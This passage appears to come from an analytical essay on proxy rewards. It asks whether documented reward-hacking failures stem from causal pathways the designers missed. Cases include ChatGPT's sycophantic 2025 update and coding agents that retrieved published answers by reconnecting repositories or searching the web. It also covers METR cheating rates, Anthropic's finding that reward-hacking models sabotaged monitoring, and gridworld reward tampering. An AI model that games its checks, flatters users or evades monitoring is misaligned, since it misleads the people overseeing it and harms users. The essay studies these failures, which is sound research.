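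The method can only find routes that are in the diagram, so a designer who leaves one out will get false reassurance. But a missed pathway may do no harm, because a path shows only a possible incentive. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) points out that a path means one variable can depend on another, not that it does, so a diagram can rule out an incentive but can't establish one.

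The criterion also misses side effects that don't affect the utility. If the utility node represents the proxy, the criterion can identify ways to raise the proxy but can't detect harm to the goal.

### A worked example

Suppose a system chooses an amount a, such as the dose of a drug. The benefit equals a and the harm equals 0.5a², so the true reward is a − 0.5a². The proxy measures only the benefit, so it equals a.

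Suppose that ordinary behaviour spreads a evenly between 0 and some upper limit L. The correlation between proxy and true reward is then

r = (1 − L/2) / √(1 − L + 4L²/15).

For L = 0.5 this gives about 0.996. In this range the average harm is only one sixth of the average benefit, and a plot of the two rewards against each other is almost a straight line. However, the true reward peaks at 0.5 when a = 1, returns to zero at a = 2 and falls to −4 at a = 4, while the proxy keeps rising.

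Ordinary behaviour earns an average true reward of about 0.21. By Laidlaw and colleagues' definition, an optimised policy that chooses a fixed amount *a* is hacking the reward once *a* exceeds about 1.76, because its true reward then falls below that average. The high correlation depends on the range of ordinary behaviour. If that range had extended to L = 2, the correlation would have been zero, and at L = 4 about −0.89.

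Three different mistakes could lead to this kind of failure:

- The designer did not know that the drug could do harm, so an effect on the goal was missing from the graph.
- The designer knew about the harm but left it out because it looked negligible. Manheim and Garrabrant describe this as a form of extremal Goodhart, in which a model omits higher-order terms that are small in the observed range.
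- The designer included the harm but gave it too little weight, for instance by using the proxy a − 0.05a². This proxy peaks at a = 10, where the true reward is −40.

Only the first is a missed causal pathway. The first two produce the same proxy, and therefore the same correlation and trained behaviour, so telling them apart requires evidence about what the designer knew.

### Other kinds of failure

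In misweighting, the designer has seen the route. The researchers who set tiny collision penalties in driving rewards obviously knew that cars can crash.

Measurement noise is error that the system's actions don't affect. It can make a high score misleading, but the system can't exploit it. Fleming and DeMets also treat noise separately, as something that can mislead researchers even when the surrogate lies on the only causal pathway. If the system can influence the error, as finasteride might have influenced biopsy results, the error is no longer just noise.

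A coding bug makes a program compute something other than what its author intended. A reversed sign, for example, makes every score wrong even if the designer understood the task perfectly. Some bugs are harder to classify. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues mention versions of Super Mario in which a particular sequence of moves lets a player run arbitrary code from inside the game, which a capable agent could use to set its own score. This bug is also a route from the agent's actions to the proxy. A bug can reasonably be counted as a missed pathway too if the system has to do something to benefit from it, as with the Mario exploit. A reversed sign is only a bug because it distorts the score whatever the system does.

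A system tampers when it interferes with the process that produces its reward, for example by rewriting the reward program. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues define tampering with the reward function as breaking a condition that the user had explicitly or implicitly assumed would hold. A pathway is missed if the designer didn't know about it, so tampering can be either a missed pathway or a known risk.

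A designer who saw a route and accepted the risk has not missed it, however bad the outcome. Nor has a designer who saw the route but thought the system could never reach it. In 2019, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues judged that reinforcement-learning agents mostly lacked the ability to tamper seriously with their rewards. A designer who relied on that judgement and left a reward program unprotected would have known about the route but misjudged the agent's abilities.

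A designer who has never considered a causal pathway has missed it, even if researchers know it well. For example, Ward, Everitt and colleagues describe how a system trained on human feedback can earn better ratings by influencing the preferences of the people who rate it.

### A rule that can be wrong

With a loose enough definition, every failure is a missed causal pathway. Mateusz's essay *Goodhart typology via structure, function, and randomness*, from the research group Convergence Analysis, asserts that all Goodhart problems stem from misunderstood causal relationships. It sorts the misunderstandings into errors about which variables affect which (structure), how they do so (function) and how random influences are distributed (randomness). The classification is useful but so broad that a wrong weight also counts as a causal misunderstanding, so nobody using it as a definition could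 discover that most proxies fail for some other reason.

Unknown mechanisms create a similar problem. Fleming and DeMets could only speculate about why the surrogates on their list had failed, because nobody fully understood the diseases or the treatments. If we can always appeal to a mechanism that nobody has identified, we can attribute any failure to a missed causal pathway.

A narrower rule avoids both problems. A failure counts as a missed causal pathway only if it passes three tests:

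1. Someone can name the route by which the system's actions affected the proxy or the goal, or an experiment has shown that such a route exists. For an unseen common cause, someone must be able to name the cause.
2. The failure would remain if the terms already in the proxy had the weights that the goal implies, and if the program had no bug that distorts scores whatever the system does.
3. There is evidence that the designer's picture of the task lacked the route or the common cause. The best evidence is a document from before the failure. The designer's own later account is weaker evidence, and an outsider's guess does not count.

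The hypothesis is that most real proxies fail because their designers missed a causal pathway. A failure counts against it if a document shows that the designer knew of the pathway. If there is no evidence either way, the cause is undetermined and the failure is excluded. The hypothesis is false if half or more of the remaining failures have other causes.

By this rule, the Hungry Thirsty participant whose agent would have drunk water forever misweighted the reward rather than missing a causal pathway, because changing the reward's four numbers would have removed the failure. The six driving rewards that scored a crash higher than a parked car also fail the second test.

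CAST passes the first two tests, since the randomised comparison established a harmful effect and the surrogate did not account for it. The third test is harder to apply because the stated hypothesis was that suppressing arrhythmias would reduce deaths, yet there was enough concern to run a trial.

The rule favours the hypothesis in two ways. It counts a bug like the one in Super Mario as a pathway, so any tally should list such cases separately. It also relies on designers' accounts of their own mistakes, and designers are probably more likely to report a failure that surprised them than a risk they knowingly took.

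## Documented failures and what their designers overlooked

Applying this rule to a real system requires knowing what its designers wanted, what they measured and why they expected the measure to serve the goal. Developers and outside researchers have published enough about a handful of systems to try this.

### A health-risk score trained on cost

Many US health systems run care management programmes, which give patients with complex needs extra attention from nurses and more primary-care appointments. The programmes are expensive, so health systems use commercial software to find the patients who would benefit most. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, studied one widely used tool. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people in the United States each year.

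The algorithm's stated goal was to find patients with complex health needs. The manufacturer trained it to predict each patient's total medical costs in the coming year from the previous year's insurance claims, and left race out of the inputs. At the hospital in the study, a score above the 97th percentile automatically marked a patient for the programme, and a score above the 55th prompted the patient's doctor to consider it.

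The predictions were about equally accurate for Black and White patients. In the top 5 percent of scores, Black patients went on to cost $35,541 on average and White patients $34,059. But Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, they had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients. Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions, so they had to be sicker to reach the same score.

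Obermeyer and colleagues simulated a fairer cut-off by swapping healthier White patients above the threshold for sicker Black patients below it, until the patients on either side were equally healthy. This swap raised the share of Black patients among those automatically marked from 17.7 to 46.5 percent.

Cost was a defensible choice because the programme existed partly to save money and sicker patients cost more on average. It was also the industry's usual choice. The Society of Actuaries, for example, compared the ten most widely used algorithms by how well they predicted cost.

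Ordinary accuracy checks would not have exposed the problem either. Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new predictors on the hospital's data, one for total costs, one for avoidable costs such as emergency visits, and one for active chronic conditions. The three sets of predictions were highly correlated, and each predictor did reasonably well on all three outcomes. But Black patients made up 14.1 percent of the highest-risk 3 percent with the total-cost predictor and 26.7 percent with the chronic-conditions predictor.

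Doctors made the final enrolment decisions, but they corrected little of the bias. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2 percent were Black. Random choice among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3 percent, while choosing the patients with the worst predicted health at each score would have given 26.9 percent.

The manufacturer's choice fits a causal graph in which need leads to care and care leads to cost. In reality, factors such as transport, trust in doctors and discrimination also affect how much care a patient receives. The graph omits these causes of the proxy, but they are not routes by which the system's actions could affect it. The case fails the first test because the algorithm ranked patients on a measure that was already wrong, rather than lowering anyone's spending to change a score.

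This failure is closest to regressional Goodhart in Manheim and Garrabrant's scheme, except that the error in the measure was related to race instead of being random. Poor access to care lowered spending without lowering need. An unseen common cause, in the sense used here, would instead have made the proxy and the goal rise and fall together.

There is also little evidence of what the manufacturer believed. Researchers had known about the spending gap for at least two decades, but this doesn't show that the designers had thought about it. Obermeyer and colleagues describe the bias as inadvertent, but they judged this from outside the company. When they contacted the manufacturer, it repeated their analysis on 3,695,943 patients. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. An index that combined predicted health with predicted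 cost cut this excess by 84 percent, to 7,758.

Chest X-rays are a better example of a common cause. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) describes a study in which Zech and colleagues trained models to identify pneumonia. The models learned to recognise scans from hospitals with higher pneumonia rates, and they did much worse on unfamiliar scans. The hospital affected both how the scan looked and how likely the patient was to be ill. Zech and colleagues were studying how well such models generalise, so their result doesn't show that any designer had overlooked the problem.

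### The ChatGPT update that flattered its users

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a ChatGPT update from April 2025 that added users' ratings to the reward. The company wanted answers that were correct, helpful, safe and consistent with its Model Spec, a public document about how its models should behave. That document explicitly discourages sycophancy, the tendency to flatter and agree. OpenAI reports that the updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

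OpenAI staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in this model "for a while" before the launch, but no pre-release test measured it. The company's researchers were also studying emotional reliance on chatbots, but that work was not yet part of the pre-release checks. Some expert testers reported that the model "felt" slightly off, though they were more concerned about its tone and style. OpenAI launched the model because the formal evaluations looked good and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. It later called the decision wrong.

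The user trial was a weak check because its measures included the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks that the company had just added to the reward. A model that had learned to earn approval by agreeing with people would probably do well in such a trial even if its answers had not improved.

The update passes the first test because agreeable answers could plausibly lead to higher ratings, and OpenAI concedes that user feedback "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses". The second test is harder to pass because different weights might have prevented the failure, if OpenAI is right that its changes weakened the main reward signal. The third test also counts against the hypothesis, since staff had discussed the risk and the company had written a rule against the behaviour. OpenAI probably knew that agreeable answers could earn higher ratings but misjudged how strong the effect would become.

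Some of OpenAI's remarks suggest that it also overlooked an effect on the goal. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) reproduces part of a first statement in which the company admitted that it had not fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. The company later added that people had begun to seek deeply personal advice from the model, which had not been a main focus. Flattery does more harm to someone deciding whether to leave a marriage than to someone choosing a font. But research on emotional reliance already existed, so someone at the company had probably thought of this.

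*GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* quotes Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher, who considered any use of thumbs-up data risky because "I don't think we understand all the ways it can go wrong". A designer can know that a measure is risky without knowing every way it could fail. The same difficulty affects the count for coding agents.

### Coding agents that looked up the answer

Developers want coding agents to write working software, but often reward them for passing tests from a real GitHub project. The project's programmers have already published the correct change, so an agent that finds it can pass the tests without solving the problem itself.

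Before Alibaba's Qwen team trained its coding model, Qwen3-Coder-Next, it knew that a task's copy of a project can accidentally include later changes that reveal the answer. The team cites earlier work on this problem in the *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026), and it took the standard precautions of removing what led to those changes. Later in training, the agents learned to get the answers in other ways, such as reconnecting the copy to the public project or downloading the project again. To the team's knowledge, nobody had reported this behavior before.

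The team kept network access because agents need it to install software and read documentation. But it blocked any command that combined a code repository link with a network access tool, and told the agent that the action was prohibited. After inspecting the agents' attempts by hand, the team concluded that the rule had effectively eliminated the cheating.

Whether the team missed a causal pathway depends on how detailed the graph is. A coarse graph would have a single route, in which the agent finds the published answer and passes the tests, and the team clearly knew about that route. A finer graph would show each way of reaching the answer separately, and some of those surprised the team.

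The finer graph is more useful for this question because the team had to know the particular routes to block them. Under that graph, the team missed a way to raise the proxy. This classification is tentative. The team knew that the answers were online and gave the agents internet access, so it arguably saw the route but underestimated what the agents could do with it. Once the team had found the new routes, keeping the network open was a known risk.

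Other developers have since had the same problem. Liquid AI's *LFM2.5-24B-A2B* (2026) reports that the company's new model searched a project's history and public websites for final answers during one stage of training. The company tightened its sandboxes, the isolated environments where agents work, and used sealed environments for its published evaluations. The model had also worked out that it was in a sandbox, which surprised the company more than the searching did.

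Liquid AI called the searching a "well-known" form of reward hacking in October 2026, months after the Qwen team's account became public. But the remark only shows what the staff knew after training. It is unclear whether they had considered the route and thought their sandboxes would block it, or whether nobody had considered it when setting up the tasks.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found similar behaviour in tests of finished models. Rogero reproduces a table from METR's June 2025 report that compares cheating rates under several prompts. The rate was 80 percent with the original instructions, 70 percent with a request not to reward hack, and 95 percent with a request to use only methods that the task's designer probably intended. The rise to 95 percent may be chance, because all the rates in the table are multiples of five, which suggests few attempts. Cheating persisted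 under every prompt, which is more informative because it makes simple misunderstanding of the instructions a poor explanation.

These figures measure how a model behaved once a loophole existed. They don't show why the loophole existed or whether the task's author had thought of it, so both remain undetermined for METR's tasks, as they do for many native loopholes (those a task's authors leave in by mistake).

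Anthropic's November 2025 paper is about the consequences of reward hacking in its production training. According to Rogero, Anthropic found that a model that learned to reward hack became much more likely to deceive people, disrupt monitoring and sabotage safety research. Further training on human feedback removed this behaviour from casual chats but not from more complex tasks.

A more successful remedy was "inoculation prompting", in which developers tell the model during training that reward hacking is acceptable. The model then learns that hacking follows instructions instead of breaking them. Developers who use this method have accepted that some of their tasks are probably hackable. Much like the Qwen team, they know about the general danger but may not know which tasks can be hacked or how. Anthropic's result concerns what hacking leads to, so it shouldn't be counted among the things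 designers overlooked.

An overlooked loophole in training may also affect how a model behaves elsewhere. Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, gave frontier models unseen programming problems in an environment that could not leak the answers. Nearly every model still tried to find the answers, mostly on the hardest problems, and some tried increasingly specialised methods when simpler ones failed. Gui argues that the models learned this habit in training environments that did leak answers.

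Liquid AI similarly suggests that patterns in its training data might explain its model's searches. Both explanations are plausible, but observing the habit in a finished model does not establish where it came from. The behaviour is also changing quickly. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a report that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks.

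### A personality reward that favoured goblins

The clearest recent case of a missed pathway did little harm. After OpenAI released GPT-5.1 in November 2025, ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" rose by 175 percent and "gremlin" by 52 percent. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the increase to "Nerdy", a personality that users could choose. Nerdy accounted for 2.5 percent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 percent of their mentions of "goblin".

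OpenAI wanted this personality to be playful, enthusiastic and wise, and used a reward signal designed to encourage that style. In 76.2 percent of the datasets that staff examined, the signal tended to score answers with "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than answers to the same problems without those words. OpenAI says it "unknowingly" gave high rewards for metaphors with creatures.

OpenAI applied the reward only when the Nerdy personality was active, but creature words increased by nearly the same proportion when it was inactive. Staff also found many of these words in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, a later model. Developers often reuse a model's answers as training examples, so a habit that one reward encourages can spread to models trained without that reward. OpenAI removed the reward and filtered the data, but GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause.

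This case passes all three tests. The comparison of scores shows how the model's choice of words affected the proxy. A smaller weight on the reward might have produced fewer goblins, but any weight large enough to encourage playfulness would still have favoured them. OpenAI says it didn't know this was happening. It apparently also hadn't expected the reward to affect answers outside the Nerdy personality, which would be an unseen effect on the goal.

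OpenAI gave this account after the event, so it is the weaker kind of evidence. It is still fairly convincing, because staff noticed the habit in November but found its source only after further investigation months later. It is less clear whether the result counts as reward hacking, because the creatures annoyed some users but charmed others, and an answer that mentioned a goblin could be just as useful as one that didn't.

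### Counting the cases

CoastRunners belongs in the same tally because OpenAI's researchers wrote that they had assumed the score would reflect the goal of finishing the race. The table lists CoastRunners and the cases above, except Anthropic's paper and Gui's experiment.

| Case | Goal | Proxy | Closest form of missed pathway | Alternative explanation | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoastRunners boat | Finish the race | Points | Unseen way to raise the proxy | None likely | Missed pathway |
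| Health-risk score | Find patients with complex needs | Next year's medical costs | None | Flawed measure, which the system's actions did not affect | Other cause |
| Pneumonia models | Identify the disease | Correct labels on training scans | Unseen common cause | Researchers were studying generalisation | Undetermined |
| ChatGPT update, April 2025 | Helpful and honest answers | Several signals, including user ratings | Unseen way to raise the proxy | Known risk and wrong weights | Other cause |
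| METR's test tasks | Complete the task as intended | Automatic score | Unseen way to raise the proxy | Task authors may have known | Undetermined |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | Write working code | Tests pass | Unseen way to raise the proxy | Known in general, but not in detail | Missed pathway (tentative) |
| LFM2.5-24B-A2B | Solve the task | Correct final answer | Unseen way to raise the proxy | Route already well known | Undetermined |
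| Nerdy personality | Playful, wise answers | Personality reward | Unseen way to raise the proxy, and unseen effect on the goal | None likely | Missed pathway |

Three of the eight cases are missed pathways, and in each the designers did not see a way to raise the proxy. Two cases have other causes, and three are undetermined. The pneumonia models are the only example of an unseen common cause, and there is no evidence that a designer overlooked it.

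Excluding the undetermined cases, three of the remaining five are missed pathways, just enough to support the hypothesis. But if one judges that the Qwen team already knew about its route, the count drops to two and the hypothesis fails.

The choice of cases matters even more than their classification. Adding the six misweighted driving rewards that Knox and colleagues found would lower the share of missed pathways to three out of eleven, or 27 percent. Those faults were visible in the published formulas, so nobody had to see a surprising accident to find them.

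### Why the count is weak evidence about frequency

These cases are far from a random sample, and even a random sample of five would be too small to give a useful estimate of how many failures are missed pathways. If three of the five were missed pathways, a standard 95 percent confidence interval for the true share would run from about 15 to 95 percent.

Well-known collections of failures favour surprising examples. Victoria Krakovna, first author of *Specification gaming*, maintains a public list of systems that met the letter of their instructions but not the intention. Rogero picks out three early examples that Krakovna's team described, the first of which is the CoastRunners boat. In the second, a simulated claw hovered in front of a ball so that a human observer thought it had grasped the ball. In the third, a simulated body exploited a fault in its simulator to slide along the ground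 instead of learning to walk. All three are easy to explain and rather funny. Collections are unlikely to include more ordinary errors, such as a reward function that gives fuel economy half the weight it deserves.

This preference for surprising failures is almost the same as a preference for pathways the designers did not foresee. Lists like Krakovna's are useful for showing that a kind of failure is possible and for suggesting what to test, but they are a poor guide to how common it is.

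A little algebra shows how large the distortion could be. Let q be the true share of failures that come from missed pathways, and suppose people publish these k times as often as other failures. The share among published failures is then

kq / (kq + 1 − q).

If k is 4 and q is 0.27, the published share is about 0.60. A modest preference for surprising stories could therefore make a cause of about a quarter of failures look like the cause of most. Nobody has measured k, so we can't use the formula to correct the count.

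A company may also explain a failure more thoroughly if it is amusing. OpenAI's account of the goblins includes several jokes and a set of commands for users who want to bring the goblins back. A company has more reason to describe a harmless, entertaining mistake than one that cost its customers money or exposed it to a lawsuit.

Some failures remain hidden because nobody outside the company can examine the system. Obermeyer and colleagues explain that most large-scale algorithms are proprietary, and that researchers without the training data and the objective can only guess at what went wrong. They could identify the cause in the health-risk algorithm because they had its inputs, predictions and objective, and data on patients' later health. The failure was visible only as a pattern across tens of thousands of records. Hidden failures like this could have any cause, including pathways that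 even the designers haven't discovered, so secrecy doesn't clearly bias the count in one direction.

In every case counted here as a missed pathway, the evidence of what the designers believed comes from an account the developers wrote afterwards. People who know the outcome find it hard to recall what they expected beforehand, and it is usually more comfortable to say they didn't know about a problem than to say they knew and went ahead. OpenAI's admission that its staff had discussed sycophancy is more credible because it made the company look worse. These doubts about memory and motive apply mainly to the cases that support the hypothesis.

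The number of cases also depends on what counts as a single failure. The Qwen team found "many new ways" of reward hacking during one training project. Counting each separately would make missed pathways look far more common, while grouping all searches for published answers together would merge the Qwen and Liquid AI cases into one. The same problem applies to social media feeds that rank posts by clicks or watch time, an obvious omission from the table. A platform's feed could count as one misspecified reward or as a separate one for every change to its ranking formula.

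To get a better estimate, researchers would need to sample proxies before knowing which ones failed. Knox and colleagues came close to this when they selected driving papers by subject and venue. For deployed systems, researchers would also need the designers' notes from before launch.

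## Proxies in simulated control tasks

Testbeds make this kind of analysis easier in one way, because the researchers who build them publish both the proxy and the true reward and usually give reasons for them. But those researchers already know the proxy is wrong when they write it, so nobody has chosen it in good faith. One can only ask whether a competent designer could have chosen it, and whether that designer would have foreseen the failure.

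### The tomato garden

In one of Leike and colleagues' gridworlds, a robot waters tomato plants by walking over them, and each watered plant has a 3 percent chance of drying out at every step. The robot's reward is the number of plants that look watered to it, while a hidden performance function counts the plants that are actually watered. If the robot stands on a certain square, a bucket covers its head and makes every plant look watered. Two standard learning agents, each trained for a million steps, learned to collect the visible reward and left the plants dry.

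Leike and colleagues write that the designer "did not plan for the existence of the bucket", but this designer is fictional. The researchers planted the bucket themselves, developing a suggestion by the philosopher Toby Ord, and presented it as a loophole the designer had missed.

"AI Safety Gridworlds" concedes that the tomato test can seem unfair, because an agent has no way of knowing that the bucket is a cheat and not a clever solution, such as a sprinkler that waters the whole garden at once. It argues that such situations are likely to arise in practice and that agents should follow the spirit of an objective, not the letter. This objection concerns what we can expect of agents, not whether designers make this kind of mistake. The mistake does have a real counterpart in the simulated claw that only seemed to grasp a ball, since both systems changed only what the observer saw. The tomato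 world's scale is less believable, because its grid has only 35 squares and a designer could hardly overlook one of them.

*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) converted the gridworlds to text and tested four language models from 2025 on them. In the tomato world, GPT-5-mini averaged 13.26 on the visible reward but 3.41 on the hidden one. GPT-4.1-mini scored 10.72 visible and 3.64 hidden, and Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored 7.78 and 3.78. Qwen3-235B-Instruct scored 5.01 on both, so it got no extra reward from the bucket, and it watered more than the other three.

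These gaps are weaker evidence of reward hacking than they appear. To stop the models from recalling the published environments, Çağatan and Zhao gave them only the grid, their own symbol and the four possible moves, without mentioning the goal or the reward. The scores show that three models spent time under the bucket, but they couldn't have been pursuing reward because they didn't know what earned it.

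Çağatan and Zhao tested how much the missing goal mattered in the boat race. When they told Qwen3-235B-Instruct to complete laps, its hidden score rose from −9.06 to 21.96. They conclude that the prompt is not the main problem, because this score is still far below the 48.42 that Qwen3-235B-Thinking reached with no instructions. But the instruction raised the score by 31 points, so the prompt accounted for a large part of the gap for this model.

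Çağatan and Zhao also trained smaller models by reinforcement learning on four of the gridworlds, but not on the tomato one. In the boat race, models with 7 and 14 billion parameters learned to step back and forth over one arrow, which gave a visible reward of about 22 and a hidden reward near zero. Qwen3-235B-Thinking had earned a visible reward of 24 by sailing laps, so the exploit earned no more visible reward than sailing the course as intended. Çağatan and Zhao attribute the result to poor exploration, since the models found the loop first and never tried a full lap.

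Researchers still use the tomato world as a benchmark. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) includes it alongside three simulated bodies with added sources of false reward, meant to model tampering or faulty sensors. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) uses five other problems from the tomato world's suite and adds text versions set in more realistic jobs, such as migrating a database.

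One proxy failure in the tomato world was unintentional. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes an attempt to learn the reward from 1,800 comparisons between pairs of runs. In many of these pairs, the run that visited more tomato squares was also the better one, so the learned reward function rewarded the robot whenever it entered a tomato square. The true reward function gave a reward only when a plant received water. A robot trained on the learned function stayed on one tomato square. The proxy failed because visits and watering had occurred together in the data.

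### Nine proxies in four simulators

Pan and colleagues wanted more complex tasks in which a designer would have to balance several aims. They chose a traffic simulator, a pandemic simulator, the Atari game Riverraid and a simulator of patients with type 1 diabetes. They argue that designers use proxies because these are easier to measure or optimise than the true reward. They sort their nine proxies into misweightings and two other types.

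- **Ontological misspecification** means that the two rewards use different quantities to capture the same concept. Congestion, for example, can mean low speeds or long commutes.
- **Scope misspecification** means that the proxy covers too small an area or too short a time. A city that can't afford to monitor every road might measure speed only on its highways and so push congestion onto local streets.

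| Simulator | Flaw in the proxy | Type | Did the true reward fall? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalises acceleration too little | Misweighting | No |
| Traffic | Penalises lane changes too little | Misweighting | Yes |
| Traffic | Uses average speed in place of commute time | Ontological | Yes |
| Traffic | Measures speed only near the merge | Scope | Yes |
| Pandemic | Penalises harm to health too little | Misweighting | No |
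| Pandemic | Ignores political cost | Ontological | Yes |
| Riverraid | Gives smooth movement too little weight | Misweighting | No |
| Riverraid | Adds a penalty for shooting | Ontological | No |
| Glucose | Uses health risk in place of cost | Ontological | Yes |

Pan and colleagues tested the proxies mainly by training neural networks of very different sizes. Larger networks earned less true reward under five of the nine proxies, and in four of those five cases the behaviour changed abruptly at a certain size. Only one of the four misweightings led to this decline in true reward, compared with four of the other five proxies.

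Nine proxies are too few to show that misweighting is the safer kind of error. If chance had decided which five did harm, a split at least this uneven in the same direction would occur about one time in six. The result also depends on what the researchers varied. The table lists the Riverraid misweighting as harmless, but when Pan and colleagues trained an agent for longer on a proxy that underpenalised jerky movement, the true reward first rose with the proxy and then fell. With that result included, two of the four misweightings did harm.

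The other Riverraid proxy rewarded a "pacifist run", in which the plane stays alive as long as possible and shoots as little as possible. The true reward was the game's score. Larger networks flew better, survived longer and passed more checkpoints, which earn points, so both rewards rose together. However, some agents exploited a bug that stops the plane at the start of the level while the rest of the simulation continues, which lets the plane survive without firing. Pan and colleagues report that they discovered this exploit rather than designing it. It is apparently the only one of the nine cases in which the researchers did not foresee a way to exploit the proxy.

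### The highway merge

The most cited failure in this set comes from the proxy that uses average speed. A learning agent controls the acceleration of a few cars, and a standard model of human driving controls the rest. Some cars must merge onto a highway from a ramp. Small networks learned to merge while slightly slowing the highway traffic, but large networks learned to stop on the ramp.

An example with made-up numbers shows why. Suppose there are 20 cars on the highway and 2 on the ramp. If the ramp cars merge, everyone drives at 25 metres per second, so the average is 25. If the first ramp car stops and blocks the second, the highway cars can drive at 30, and the average over all 22 cars is

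(20 × 30 + 2 × 0) / 22 ≈ 27.3.

Blocking the ramp scores higher on the proxy. Over 1,500 metres, each highway driver saves 10 seconds, or 200 seconds in total, but the two ramp drivers never arrive. Once each has waited an extra 100 seconds, their combined delay cancels the saving, and the delay keeps growing. The proxy doesn't reflect this growth because a stopped car's speed stays at zero however long its commute becomes.

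The failure also depends on the mix of traffic. With n cars on the highway, m on the ramp, a speed of v when cars merge and a speed of u when they don't, blocking raises the average only if

u / v > 1 + m / n.

In the example, blocking gives a higher average speed than merging (1.2 versus 1.1). The two strategies would tie with four cars on the ramp, and merging would score higher with five. A growing queue would eventually make blocking score lower than merging, provided that the average included every waiting car. A proxy that measures speed only near the merge might not include them.

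Pan and colleagues found a negative correlation between average speed and the true reward, the only one among the cases they tested, while Laidlaw and colleagues found a positive one. The two groups sampled different behaviour. Pan and colleagues compared 30 whole runs of a trained network, and did the same for a network at the very start of its training. Neither network had learned to drive from people. Laidlaw and colleagues compared individual moments in runs by a policy that imitates the human-driving model. Faster traffic means shorter commutes when everyone merges, but if a policy blocks the ramp in some runs and not in others, the runs with the fastest traffic can have the longest commutes. Both findings can therefore be correct, but only the positive one bears on whether average speed would have looked reasonable before training.

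Published designs for automated merging show which proxies practitioners choose. *Autonomous Ramp Merge Maneuver Based on Reinforcement Learning with Continuous Action Space* (2018) used the merging car's speed to represent promptness. *Cooperative Highway Work Zone Merge Control based on Reinforcement Learning* (2020) is a closer match. Its final reward depended on the average speed of all vehicles in one zone near a lane closure. That proxy has both flaws that Pan and colleagues studied separately, although the design included another term for cars travelling below 30 kilometres per hour.

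Other designs guard against stalled cars. *Towards Robust On-Ramp Merging via Augmented Multimodal Reinforcement Learning* (2022) measured congestion by average lane speeds but added a term for the time a car takes to merge. In *Mixed Traffic Control and Coordination from Pixels* (2023), the reward for intersections included the number of stopped vehicles. *Z-Merge* (2025) penalized actions that lengthen queues and added a deadlock penalty that grows as a car nears the end of the acceleration lane. The stated purpose of the deadlock penalty is to keep merging cars from stopping there.

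So average speed is a realistic part of a reward, but a competent designer would probably not use it alone. This doesn't show whether designers usually foresee the blocked ramp, because a published penalty for deadlock may have been planned from the start or added after somebody watched a car fail to merge.

### Health and cost change places

Before the diabetes simulator became a testbed, Fox, Lee and colleagues (2020) used it in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Closed-Loop Blood Glucose Control* to train an agent to give insulin every five minutes. Their reward was the negative of a medical risk score, which rises as glucose gets too high or too low. The score is 25 at both 70 and 280 milligrams per decilitre, and it penalises low glucose more steeply because low glucose can quickly become dangerous.

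Fox and colleagues recognised that this reward could lead to dangerous behaviour if used alone. The reward is always negative, and a run ends when the patient's glucose reaches an extreme level, so an agent can maximise its total by ending the run as soon as possible. With their discount factor of 0.99, an agent whose patient stayed at a risk of 25 forever would lose 25 / (1 − 0.99) = 2,500 points, and it could avoid most of that loss by quickly giving a fatal dose. Fox and colleagues therefore subtracted 100,000 points whenever glucose fell below 10 or rose above 1,000.

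This loophole is realistic because the risk score is medically sound, and the problem comes from how rewards add up and when the simulation stops. Later designers also guard against it. *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies a penalty that grows with the time remaining, so ending early is always worse. The controller in *Interpretable Language Model for Closed-Loop Type 1 Diabetes Control* (2026) loses 15,000 points if predicted glucose falls to 39 or below.

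Pan and colleagues took a similar health-risk score as the proxy but did not use this loophole. They made expected cost the true reward, reasoning that a poorer patient may prefer the cheapest treatment to the safest. They priced an emergency visit for low glucose at $1,350 and a unit of insulin at $0.32. Larger networks lowered the risk further but used more insulin, and the total cost rose.

At these prices, one avoided emergency visit pays for about 4,200 units of insulin. A treatment that uses 10 extra units a day costs $1,168 more per year, so it saves money only if it prevents at least 0.87 visits a year. For a patient who rarely needs emergency care, better control will usually appear to cost more than it saves.

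Laidlaw and colleagues used the same simulator with the roles reversed. Their true reward is a standard measure of health risk, and their proxy prioritises keeping the cost of insulin low. An agent trained on the proxy uses little insulin and lets glucose go far outside the healthy range. The same sparing use of insulin could count as reward hacking in one paper and as the desired behaviour in the other.

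Neither arrangement matches the usual relationship between cost and health very well. The two do conflict, and Pan and colleagues cite research showing that some patients use less insulin than they need because of its price. But those patients are giving up health to save money, and it would be odd to describe their health as a faulty measure of their spending. The cost calculation also leaves out the chronic complications of high glucose, which are harmful and expensive to treat. Laidlaw and colleagues more naturally treat health as the true reward, but cost is a less natural proxy. A health system might well reward low spending, as the health-risk score trained on cost suggests, but a designer of insulin controllers has little reason to.

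The published controllers support this. The reward functions of all four discussed here use glucose levels or the risk that follows from them, and none includes a term for money. The 2026 diabetes testbed deducts 0.005 points per unit for some insulin doses, but to discourage excessive treatment, not to save money.

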